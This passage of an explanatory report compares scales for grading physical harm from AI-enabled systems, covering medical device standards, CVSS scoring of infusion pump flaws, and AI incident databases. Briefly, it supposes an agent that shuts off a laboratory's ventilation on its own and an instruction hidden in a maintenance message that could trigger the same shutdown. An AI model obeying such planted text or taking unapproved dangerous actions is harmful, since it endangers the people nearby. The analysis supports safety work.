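| NCC MERP | F | Intervention to sustain life would make it H |

The WHO scale and both ISO/TR 24971 scales put the seizure in the middle. Rated by potential severity, it would get the top grade on both ISO/TR 24971 scales, because the overdose could have been fatal if it had been larger or the patient more vulnerable.

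The FDA category is the least certain. A hospital stay isn't one of the three criteria for a serious injury, so two nights under observation don't determine the category. A long seizure that interferes with breathing clearly qualifies because it threatens life, but a short one that would have stopped without treatment may not, even though the patient had much the same experience and spent just as long in hospital.

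The NCC MERP index ranks danger to life above permanent damage. A patient who needs a ventilator for an hour and then recovers completely is in category H, while a patient left with a permanent disability is in category G, which is lower. The order of the letters therefore doesn't always match how badly patients fared.

### Missed and late diagnoses

Many AI-enabled devices analyse scans, heart signals or blood samples and never touch the patient, so any harm comes from a wrong or late result.

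ISO/TR 24971 has an annex on laboratory tests that applies well to these devices. In one example, a manufacturer assigns wrong values to the material used to calibrate a blood analyser, so the analyser reports glucose levels that are too high. The hazardous situation occurs when the laboratory doesn't notice the error and sends a wrong result to the doctor. P1 is the probability of reaching that point, and P2 is the probability that the doctor then believes the result, acts on it and harms the patient. A moderate error can be more dangerous than an absurd one, because doctors usually question a result that makes no sense but are likely to accept a plausible one.

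The severity of a missed diagnosis also depends on what would have happened with a correct one. Suppose an AI system misses the same kind of tumour in 100 patients, and 70 of them die. Even with prompt treatment, 40 would have died. The misses therefore caused 30 extra deaths, but nobody can tell which of the 70 patients would have lived.

For each patient who died, the probability that the miss caused the death is 30 out of 70, or 43%, so a rater who strictly applies the WHO's balance of probabilities would attribute none of the deaths to the missed diagnosis, unless the delay also hastened death in the short term. Under the FDA's much broader rule, all 70 could count, because MDCPP's *21 CFR Part 803*, a copy of the regulation, includes any death in which a device "may have been a factor". Neither total is close to the 30 extra deaths, which can be found by comparing groups of patients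 but not by grading cases one by one.

A real report described by Babic and colleagues shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from Heart Flow Analysis, a test for heart disease. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a CT scan showed that the result was wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to an analyst rather than the software.

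Babic and colleagues consider "injury" inaccurate because the device didn't cause the harm, though they note that user error can be a factor in a reportable event. It is harder to decide what the injury was. The catheterisation is a poor measure of it, because the patient might have needed the procedure even if the result had been correct. The harm is whatever the delay added, such as the chest pain or any heart damage that earlier treatment would have prevented.

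### Reports and recalls of AI-enabled devices

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports about AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device events. Of these, 857 were reports of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths. Both people who died used a blood glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device.

The totals are a poor guide to AI-enabled devices in general, because 594 of the reports, or 63%, were about two products. The glucose monitor accounted for 275, and a system that identifies microbes in patient samples accounted for 319, mostly for misidentifications. A misidentified microbe can lead to the wrong treatment and endanger a patient's life, but Babic and colleagues often couldn't tell from the reports how severe the consequences were. MAUDE has no severity field beyond the three event categories.

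It also lacks much of the information a rater needs to grade an event. The location was missing from all 943 reports and the date from 32%. In 73% of the reports, nothing showed whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Some manufacturers had tried to find out more but got no reply from the user.

The number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous a device is either. Many of the glucose monitor's malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody suffered a severe outcome, but the same failure could easily be fatal another time. Researchers can't turn the reports into rates without knowing how often people use each device.

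Some errors are never reported because they can't be detected from a single patient's case. If a program gives a patient an 80% probability of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be working correctly. But if it gives each of 100 patients an 80% probability and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong.

*From model failure to system harm*, a review of how AI errors reach patients, cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Babic and colleagues found a lower share, with 9% of reports classified as injury or death, but the samples differ, and neither percentage measures the risk to a patient.

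*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised by August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8%) had a recall. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one.

Problems with how people used the device were the most common, affecting 12 of the 43. Ren and colleagues estimated that such problems roughly tripled the rate of recall, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7, so the true effect could be anything from none to very large. Their analysis also counts only whether a recall occurred, so a Class I recall for a potentially fatal fault has the same weight as a Class III recall for a harmless one. To find out how severe the hazards were, a researcher would need the class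 of each recall and, for Class II, the FDA's assessment behind it.

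## Can a software vulnerability score express bodily injury?

An infusion pump gives a patient a drug at a set rate. It is also a computer, often on a hospital network, so it can have flaws that an attacker could exploit. Security specialists call these flaws vulnerabilities and usually grade them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10.

A US government advisory council commissioned the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in 2003. FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, took it over in 2005. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, but many published scores still use version 3.1 from 2019.

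### Eight metrics and a formula

The core of version 3.1 is the base score, which describes the vulnerability itself. FIRST also defines temporal metrics, for features that change over time, and environmental metrics, for the place where the system is installed. An analyst can use these metrics to adjust the base score.

Suppose a pump accepts commands over the hospital network without checking who sent them. An attacker who can reach the network can change the infusion rate without a password or help from anyone else. The flaw exposes no data and doesn't shut the pump down. The table shows the flaw's value on each of the eight base metrics, with the number that *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists for that value.

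| Metric | What it describes | Value for the pump | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs preparation or extra knowledge | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None | 0.85 |
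| Scope (S) | Whether the attack crosses a security boundary | Unchanged | Determines the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | Loss of secrecy | None | 0 |
| Integrity (I) | Loss of trustworthy data or commands | High | 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | Loss of access to the system | None | 0 |

The calculation goes through three sub-scores, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* calls the impact sub-score, the impact score and the exploitability score. If the scope is unchanged, the formulas are:

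- Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × impact sub-score
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = impact + exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero too. For the pump, the calculation is:

- Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 × 0.44 × 1) = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
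- Base score = 7.48, rounded up to 7.5, which is high

More than half of this score comes from how easy the attack is. *Vulnerability Metrics*, by NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, describes CVSS as a measure of severity, not risk. But a CVSS score rises when more people could carry out the attack, so it doesn't measure severity in the sense used for injuries. It doesn't estimate probability either.

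### The pump and the printer

Suppose an office printer has a similar flaw. Anyone on the network can alter the documents it prints, without a password or anyone else's help. The flaw exposes no data, and the printer keeps running. All eight metrics have the same values as for the pump, so the base score is again 7.5.

The pump could kill a patient, while the printer could produce a wrong invoice. The formula can't separate these outcomes because confidentiality, integrity and availability describe what happens to the system, and no metric describes what the changed command does to a person. A "High" integrity impact, for example, means the attacker can change everything the system protects, or something important enough to have serious consequences for the system.

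This combination of eight values is also common. Mell and colleagues found it in 1,626 of the 73,446 vulnerabilities that had version 3.1 scores in the National Vulnerability Database in January 2021.

A flaw can even score higher than one that is more physically dangerous. If the printer's flaw also let the attacker read every stored document and switch the printer off, all three impact metrics would be high and the score would be 9.8. An office that fixed vulnerabilities strictly in order of base score would fix this printer before a pump that an attacker could use to give a fatal overdose.

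A vulnerability's score can depend heavily on how an attacker reaches the device. *ICS Medical Advisory*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a flaw in a real infusion pump, the BD Alaris system, that lets someone with a physical connection change its configuration without logging in. All three impact metrics are high, but the flaw scores only 6.8. It would score 9.8 if an attacker could do the same over a network. The three extra points would reflect easier access, since the configuration changes could hurt a patient just as badly either way.

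Scope has a similar effect. Clinicians adjust some insulin pumps with a separate device called a programmer. Coley and Chase (2019), in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, treat an attack that goes through a vulnerable programmer to the pump as a change of scope, because the flaw is in one device and the effect is in another. A changed scope has its own formula:

- Impact = 7.52 × (impact sub-score − 0.029) − 3.25 × (impact sub-score − 0.02)^15
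- Base score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), with the same maximum and rounding

With the other seven values as before, the score rises from 7.5 to 8.6. The patient may receive exactly the same overdose.

### Where the formula came from

The constants look arbitrary, and the specification gives no reason for them or for the fifteenth power. Mell and colleagues explain how they came about. In 2014 and 2015, the committee that maintains CVSS described a set of real vulnerabilities by their metric values and labelled each with one of five severity levels. It then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each vulnerability in the right range of scores. They couldn't find one that fitted every case, so the specification accepts a deviation of up to 0.5 points from the correct range. The committee didn't publish the data others would need to repeat the work.

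Mell and colleagues tested the equation in NIST report IR 8409. They chose the 66 most common combinations of metric values, which covered 90% of the scored vulnerabilities in the database. Twelve members of the CVSS committee then ranked the combinations. A program showed them two at a time, and they judged whether the two were equally severe or one was more severe or much more severe than the other. Members took 3.5 hours on average.

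The researchers merged the twelve rankings by a voting procedure. They then looked for scores that fit the merged ranking while staying as close as possible to the real CVSS scores. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.13 points. When they chose the fitted scores to keep the largest gap small, that gap was 0.40 points. Only one of the 66 combinations had a CVSS score in the wrong severity band, and it missed the right one by 0.2 points.

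These errors are small, but the committee members had supplied only comparisons. The researchers built the fitted scores from the CVSS scores themselves, for example by taking the median score of all combinations that the merged ranking treated as equal. A mean distance of 0.13 therefore shows that the equation ranks common vulnerabilities in nearly the order its maintainers would choose, but not that a score such as 7.5 is the right number for any of them.

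The members also disagreed in ways the merged ranking doesn't show. On average, two members' rankings conflicted on 22.5% of the pairs of combinations, including 14.4% that they put in opposite orders. One member did the exercise twice and contradicted the first attempt on 27.9% of pairs. The members ranked fixed metric values, so the study doesn't cover whether analysts would choose the same values for a real flaw. A survey of 196 CVSS users addresses that question.

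The study also did not test whether the scores match harm to people. The members saw only metric values, so they couldn't tell whether a combination belonged to a pump or a printer, and they were asked to judge severity apart from any particular installation. Researchers would have to compare the scores with a separate rating of the harm an attack could do to a person.

Spring and other researchers had criticised the formula in a 2021 article, before the NIST study. Mell and colleagues accept the main objection, that the formula turns ordered categories such as "low" and "high" into numbers and then does arithmetic that the categories can't support. They defend the scores only as a way to rank vulnerabilities.

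### Human safety in version 4.0

According to Coley and Chase, version 2 of CVSS had a metric called "collateral damage potential", which combined loss of life with damage to property and lost productivity or revenue. FIRST dropped the metric in version 3.0 in 2015. Several members of the group that advised Coley and Chase had found it useful.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) includes human safety again, in two places. Both use the consequence categories of IEC 61508, a standard for the safety of electronic control systems:

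| IEC 61508 category | Harm | Supplemental Safety value in CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | Present |
| Critical | One death | Present |
| Marginal | Major injuries to one or more people | Present |
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | Negligible |

The first place to record bodily injury is an optional supplemental metric called Safety. A manufacturer can set it to "present" to warn customers that an attack could predictably cause at least a major injury. The Safety metric never changes the score, and leaving it out doesn't mean that the product is safe.

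The second place is in the environmental metrics, which the organisation using the product fills in. These include a value, also called Safety, for effects on integrity or availability beyond the vulnerable system. This value can change the score.

Version 4.0 no longer uses the old equation. Its designers sorted about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and scored each group based on the resulting order. Smaller adjustments separate the combinations within a group. Effects beyond the vulnerable system have three levels, and a flaw can reach the top level only if the user has selected Safety. The infusion pump flaw has no effects on other systems, so the base metrics put it at the lowest level. If the hospital selects Safety, the flaw moves to the top level, which normally raises the score.

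This lets a hospital score the pump higher than the printer. But the hospital has to calculate that score itself, because public sources such as the National Vulnerability Database typically provide only base scores, according to FIRST. Anyone who compares vulnerabilities by their published scores will usually miss the danger to patients.

Even a full score gives little information about how severe the injury could be. Suppose one flaw lets an attacker make the lathe robot in the first case break a worker's arm, and another lets an attacker give several patients fatal overdoses. If a fracture counts as a major injury, both flaws get the same Safety value. A user could record the IEC 61508 category separately, but the score would not show the difference.

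The same FIRST specification lists "life or property threatened" among the factors outside the scope of CVSS that an organisation may need to consider in these decisions.

### Questions about patients

Coley and Chase wrote their rubric at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, under a contract with the FDA. They found that CVSS and its guidance, which came from office and business computing, didn't adequately reflect the clinical environment or possible effects on patients. They kept the formula from version 3.0, which is the same in version 3.1, and added questions to help analysts choose the metric values. The FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* records the agency's decision to qualify the rubric as a development tool for medical devices.

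To score confidentiality, integrity and availability, analysts consider whether an attacker could read, change or block each of six types of data or functions, including diagnosis, the delivery of therapy and the clinical workflow. If changed data could alter a dose, or prevent or significantly delay treatment, the integrity impact is high. If it could cause only a short delay with no clinical importance, the impact is low. A high rating for any one type makes the whole metric high.

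The clinical setting can therefore affect the score. Coley and Chase give the example of a flaw that keeps a doctor from seeing a device's recent history for five seconds. That delay may not affect the diagnosis, but a one-minute delay in an emergency room could be fatal.

The attacker can change the infusion pump's rate, so the integrity impact is high and the score is still 7.5. The rubric adds a flag for possible effects on patient safety, which means the manufacturer may need a separate hazard analysis. Analysts can also record their answers in an extended vector, a line of codes next to the usual CVSS values. These codes show that the flaw affects therapy, but the formula uses neither the codes nor the flag.

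Unknown answers affect the score because the rubric treats them as the worst case. If the analysts can't tell whether the pump's flaw also exposes patient records, they must rate the confidentiality impact as high, which raises the score from 7.5 to 9.1. The possibility that the overdose could kill would not raise the score.

The rubric also doesn't count patients. A flaw in a pacemaker affects the person who wears it, but a flaw in a device that programs pacemakers might affect every patient whose pacemaker it adjusts. Coley and Chase suggest recording the number of affected patients, possibly without including it in the score.

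### A score for robots

In *Towards an Open Standard for Assessing the Severity of Robot Security Vulnerabilities*, Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) argue that CVSS can't accurately measure the severity of robot vulnerabilities, because a robot's safety depends on its security. An attacker who takes control of a robot arm may be able to override the limits that protect people nearby.

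The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) builds on version 3 of CVSS and adds safety and other factors, such as the vulnerability's age, to the calculation. Unlike the MITRE flag, the safety value can change the score, so a flaw that endangers a worker can score higher than one that only exposes the robot's data.

The safety metric separates danger to people from danger to the surroundings, but it doesn't grade injuries. A small robot that could bruise a hand and a large one that could crush a skull can both receive the same value for human harm. Including safety in a single score also makes the result harder to interpret, since a high number could come from a dangerous machine, an easy attack or both.

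### Decisions instead of scores

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, where Spring worked at the time of the NIST study, developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. Analysts answer a few questions, and their answers determine which action the tree recommends. For an organisation deciding when to install a fix, the possible actions are to defer it, schedule it for the next routine update, install it sooner than usual or install it immediately.

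SSVC has a separate safety question with the four IEC 61508 categories, so it distinguishes between a major injury, one death and several deaths. The analyst combines this answer with the damage to the organisation's essential work to get a grade for human impact. The decision tree then combines that grade with whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is and whether an attack can be automated.

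The infusion pump's safety grade would be critical if an attacker could kill one patient, and catastrophic if the flaw let the attacker reach pumps throughout the hospital. The printer's grade would be negligible. An analyst can see this difference in the safety grades even if other factors lead to the same action for both devices.

Software suppliers lose some of the detail when they use SSVC, because their version of the tree has only two safety grades, minimal and significant. Analysts can also use CVSS values in SSVC. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* lists the values from version 4.0, including Safety, in machine-readable form.

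SSVC suits decisions about fixes better than a single score does, because an organisation can decide in advance how much weight to give danger to people. It is less suitable for comparing injuries across organisations, because "install immediately" could mean either that several people might die or that a flaw could stop the organisation from working.

### A score for AI agents

OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. Version 0.5, from late 2025, averages a CVSS base score with a second score, from 0 to 10, for features that can make an agent riskier, such as autonomy, tool access and memory that persists between tasks. It then multiplies the average by a factor for how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw.

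The second score describes the agent's capabilities rather than the injury, so averaging it with the base score can understate a serious injury. Suppose a vulnerability in the dosing system from the second case has a base score of 9.0, the system has an agent score of 4.0, and the threat factor is 1. The result is 6.5. If the manufacturer gives the system more autonomy and its agent score rises to 8.0, the result becomes 8.5, although the overdose an attacker could cause is no worse.

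Autonomy is worth considering because an agent that acts without approval gives staff less chance to stop an attack. But this affects the probability of harm more than its severity. A hospital would still need a separate grade for how severely the patient could be harmed, from drowsiness to death.

### Harm without an attacker

All of these methods apply to flaws that someone could exploit. None of the four invented cases involves an attacker, so there may be no vulnerability to score.

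Four of the eight metrics describe how an attacker gets in, and no one attacked the dosing system. If an analyst gave it the same values as the infusion pump anyway, 3.89 points of its score would come from ease of attack.

If someone could hide an instruction in a maintenance message that made the ventilation agent shut off the air, an analyst could score that vulnerability with CVSS. The laboratory staff would face the same danger as when the agent acted on its own, but that earlier case would have no CVSS score.

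Even after an attack, the score describes the vulnerability, not the injury. In version 4.0, users can record that attackers have exploited a flaw, but the default already assumes this, so a patient's death wouldn't raise a score that used the default. One attack on a flaw might cause a seizure and another might kill, but the flaw's base score would be the same. To record what happened to each patient, someone has to grade the event itself.

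## How do AI incident databases grade physical harm?

The AI Incident Database, maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. The editors' form has no field for severity. Other organisations grade severity when they classify the records afterwards, including the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

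### CSET's first severity scale

CSET created its first taxonomy for the database in 2021. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and reviewers checked their work. One of the fields was the overall severity of harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines five grades:

| Grade | Harm to people | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None mentioned | Minor inconvenience or expense |
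| Minor | None mentioned | Limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties, or nearly so |
| Moderate | People injured, or nearly injured | Material effects on the same kinds of interests or on finances, or nearly so |
| Severe | A small number gravely injured or killed, or almost | Significant disruption of a region or country, or nearly so |
| Critical | Many killed, or almost killed | Serious disruption of a country or the world, or nearly so |

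The scale mixes actual and potential severity. A driverless bus with 40 passengers that stops just short of a cliff can be rated "critical", while a car that kills one pedestrian is only "severe". The scale also mixes kinds of harm, since a "severe" incident might be a death or a regional financial disruption that injured nobody. It is coarse at the lower end, where no grade below "moderate" includes injury, so a bruise gets the same grade as a broken arm.

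CSET recorded separately whether harm had occurred and whether anyone had died. Of the 100 incidents it classified, 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear. For those 44, a reader can't tell whether the severity grade describes harm that occurred.

The totals also show that at least one fatal incident has a grade below "severe" or no grade, although a single death is enough for "severe". Eight of the 100 incidents involved a death, but only six are graded "severe", and at most one can be "critical", because the remaining grades and "unclear" account for 93. Perhaps the annotators doubted that the AI system had caused the death. The field for deaths is therefore a better way to find fatal incidents than the severity grade.

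### Why CSET changed its approach

Hoffmann and Frase's 2023 framework for CSET drew on a year of annotating AI incidents. Annotators decide whether a harm is tangible or intangible and, if tangible, whether it occurred, nearly occurred or could plausibly occur later. The framework doesn't give an overall severity grade.

Hoffmann and Frase separated tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm. An outsider can see a broken arm and verify it afterwards. A violent video might make a child cry, but it could also harm the child without causing tears. In 2020, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this harmed the referee or the fans.

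Separating actual from potential harm is useful because records of actual harm show how well existing safeguards work and can reveal unexpected dangers, while records of potential harm help developers fix a weakness before it injures someone. CSET dropped the distinction for intangible harm because it was too hard to make and the reports often lacked the necessary detail.

Any injury counts as physical harm, even scraped skin, and so does a shortened life. But the AI system's behaviour must have contributed to the harm. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after maintenance. Hoffmann and Frase don't count the crash as AI harm, even though the train used AI.

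The framework is good for finding physical harms but can't rank them, since it classes both a scraped knee and a death as tangible harms that occurred. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and the number of people affected to future work. The database's "AI tangible harm level" field records how close the harm came to happening, not how severe it was. By 2024, annotators had classified 214 incidents with the CSET taxonomy, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

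### How the MIT tracker grades an incident

The MIT AI Incident Tracker brings severity grades back, with a language model as the rater. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and reviewing that many by hand would take a great deal of time. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the process:

1. The tool collects the raw reports that the AI Incident Database holds on an incident.
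2. A language model summarises the incident, identifies the reported harms in each category, and classifies the type of risk and its cause.
3. In a separate request, the model grades the severity of those harms. It receives only structured information about them, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong classifications.
4. The tool stores the grades with a short justification for each decision. It also records how confident a reader can be, based on whether the reports contained enough information.

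The justifications let a reader who doubts a grade check the reasoning behind it. But an error in the second step carries over to the third. If the summary leaves out a head injury, the model can't grade it.

The scale runs from 1, negligible, to 5, catastrophic. The tracker originally had ten categories of harm, covering physical harm, financial loss, loss of privacy, toxic content, unequal treatment, damage to property, infrastructure and the environment, and harm to people's rights or to democratic norms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A pilot study in June 2026 still used the original ten.

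Each incident gets a separate grade in every category, so a large financial loss can't raise the grade for physical harm as it could on CSET's first scale. Mylius doesn't claim that harms with the same grade in different categories are equally bad. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page lists scores for the direct and indirect harm described in the reports.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its grading criteria as quantifiable, but the text of the taxonomy page doesn't state them for physical harm. Readers can't tell from that text whether one death is a 4 or a 5, or what grade a broken arm should get.

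"Negligible" is also ambiguous, because it includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being graded. A biased recruitment program that never endangered anyone gets "negligible" for physical harm, and so might a robot that scratched someone's hand. A researcher therefore can't count minor injuries by counting negligible grades, and would have to go back to the incident reports.

The grades can change without any new information about an accident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the tracker was using Claude Sonnet 4 to grade incidents, and that the team planned to regrade the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions after a pilot comparing models' grades with those of two human reviewers. Anyone who cites a grade should record when they retrieved it.

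The tracker also assigns each incident to one of the EU AI Act's risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. The levels depend mainly on what a system is for, so readers can learn little from them about how badly anyone was hurt.

### Grades in policy and law

The OECD paper by Perset and Aranda has three grades for actual harm. An AI incident includes any injury or harm to health. A serious AI incident includes a death or serious harm to health. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. Potential harm has a separate scale of hazards and serious hazards.

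The top OECD grade, "disaster", depends partly on where the harm occurs. If an AI system's error derails a train and injures 60 people, the casualties might overwhelm the only hospital in a remote region, while a capital city could treat them without much disruption. The accident might therefore count as a disaster in the remote region but not in the capital, even though the injuries would be equally severe.

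The EU AI Act has only one grade, the "serious incident". *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes the full definition, which covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident that kills one person therefore gets the same grade as one that kills hundreds.

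Under Article 73, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident to the authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance on this duty is meant to align with the OECD's framework where possible. The guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers report serious incidents to the AI Office under a different article.

The European Commission published the draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, the date that a published copy of *Article 73* gives for the reporting duty. The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The European Commission's *AI Act* page mentions this package in connection with a new ban that starts in December 2026. Providers should check the amended timetable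 before relying on the August date.

California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53, sets a much higher threshold. According to Gomez and colleagues, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. These numbers are easier to apply than the word "serious", but an incident that seriously injured 40 people would fall below the casualty threshold. For some other events, such as the theft of a model's weights, the law requires only a death, bodily injury or property damage.

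### Grading the driverless car

In the third case, a driverless car hits a pedestrian, who dies. The table assumes that the car's AI system contributed to the collision.

| Scale | Grade | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's first taxonomy | Severe, with a death recorded | Many deaths would make it critical |
| CSET's 2023 framework | Tangible harm that occurred | If the pedestrian had escaped unhurt, it would be a near miss |
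| MIT tracker, physical harm | Above negligible, but the exact grade depends on the anchors | A revised model or new instructions |
| OECD | Serious AI incident | Disruption of a whole community could make it a disaster |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | More deaths would not change the grade |

On CSET's first scale, the incident would still be "severe" if the pedestrian had narrowly escaped death by jumping clear. Only the separate fields for deaths and near misses would show the difference.

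Gomez and colleagues graded psychological harm among chatbot users on a five-level scale with quantified descriptors, where 4 is severe and 5 is catastrophic. The harm didn't reach 4 in any category, even though people had reported hospitalisations and deaths. A car killing a pedestrian is a much clearer case of physical harm, but this result is a reason not to assume that every reported death leads to a top MIT grade.

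The EU grade doesn't determine whether the manufacturer has to report the death under Article 73. The 10-day reporting deadline applies only if the system falls under that article, and the Act leaves most requirements for type-approved vehicles to separate vehicle laws.

### Who reports, and what gets counted

A fatal collision with a driverless car is very likely to make the news. The broken arm in the factory and the seizure at home probably won't, unless someone sues or a regulator publishes a report. A public database may therefore contain only the most severe of the three injuries.

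Wei and Heim describe existing AI incident databases as voluntary and crowdsourced, and most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Companies and governments contribute little, and the records often lack the information needed to prevent similar accidents. In the United States, by contrast, reports of pesticide injuries come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and hospitals. A similar network for AI would provide reports of injuries that journalists never hear about and better medical information.

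Language and location also affect which incidents are recorded. In March 2023, more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English, according to Hoffmann and Frase. Atherton and McGregor (2026) warn in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events are likely to be overrepresented. Accidents inside private organisations may be underrepresented, which is a particular problem for data on factory robots. A country with no records may still have had incidents.

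Incident counts, like counts of medical device reports, don't show the rate of harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* points out that they depend on how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI systems, and how often those systems cause harm for a given amount of use. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars and 20 reported injuries in one year, then 3,000 cars and 40 reported injuries the next. Reported injuries have doubled, but reported injuries per car have fallen by a third. If newspapers had also started covering minor collisions in the second year, the real fall would be larger.

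### Injuries that change after the report

News reports rarely contain enough medical detail to grade an injury precisely. "Taken to hospital with serious injuries" could describe a clean fracture or permanent brain damage. The AI Incident Database's own summary of an incident is usually only about 500 characters long, and Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out victims' names when they aren't needed to understand the harm. Leaving out names protects privacy but makes it harder for a researcher to match the record with a medical or police report.

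Injuries can also worsen after the initial news coverage. Suppose the pedestrian was alive when the first article appeared and died in hospital ten days later. Under the database's rules, an article about the death belongs in the existing record, and editors should update the summary because the harm has changed. But someone has to notice the article and submit it. If nobody does, the record will still describe an injured pedestrian, and a count of deaths will be one too low.

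If reports of a grave injury leave out the victim's later death, CSET's first severity grade would stay the same, because "severe" covers both grave injury and death. An MIT grade could be too low if the model was not given a report of the death. A grade can also be too high, for example if early reports describe a life-threatening injury and the patient leaves hospital the next day.

### One record, several injuries

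An incident record can cover more than one accident. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as a specific event or a "traceable episode", which can include a series of related events. They usually prefer separate records when the victims and dates are independently documented, but they also allow one record for the whole series and another for a single event within it if both would help people searching the database.

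Suppose a software fault makes delivery robots knock down six people in a month, and each person breaks a wrist. Depending on press coverage, editors might create one record for the series, six records, or one for the series and another for the best-documented fall. A researcher counting records would find one, six or two incidents. In the last case, adding up the injuries in both records would count one broken wrist twice and give a total of seven.

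The choice can also affect the severity grade, because a model that grades the whole series counts all six injured people together and might grade it higher than any single fall. To compare the series with another incident, a researcher needs to know how many people each record covers and how badly each was hurt.

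## How is harm graded when nobody was hurt?

The ventilation agent in the fourth case turned off a laboratory's air without hurting anyone, so the event gets the lowest possible rating for actual severity. To grade its potential severity, a rater has to choose one of the ways the event could have ended.

### Worst conceivable, worst credible or most likely

The worst conceivable outcome is the worst one that is physically possible, however many things would have to go wrong. The worst credible outcome is the worst one that doesn't depend on a far-fetched chain of events. The most likely outcome is what would usually have happened if nobody had stepped in.

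Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) grade near misses, which they call close calls, by the worst credible outcome. *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, reprints their severity table. For harm to staff, the table rates an event as minor if first aid is enough, moderate if one or two people lose working time or have medical expenses, major if one or two people go to hospital, and catastrophic if someone dies or at least three people go to hospital.

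Suppose four people are using a solvent in the laboratory, and a cylinder of carbon monoxide stands in a cabinet that relies on the same ventilation. The table gives the shutdown's grades on the VA scale and on the five-grade example scale from ISO/TR 24971.

| Outcome chosen | What might have happened | VA grade | ISO/TR 24971 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Solvent vapour builds up, people get headaches and leave | Minor | Negligible |
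| Worst credible | The person nearest the solvent faints and needs hospital treatment | Major | Serious |
| Worst conceivable | The cylinder leaks while the air is off, and all four die | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The same event can get the lowest or the highest grade on either scale. On the VA scale, raters then combine the severity grade with probability to get a score from 1 to 3, and a 3 normally leads to a full investigation. A minor event always scores 1 and a catastrophic one always scores 3. A major event scores 2 unless the hospital expects it to happen several times a year.

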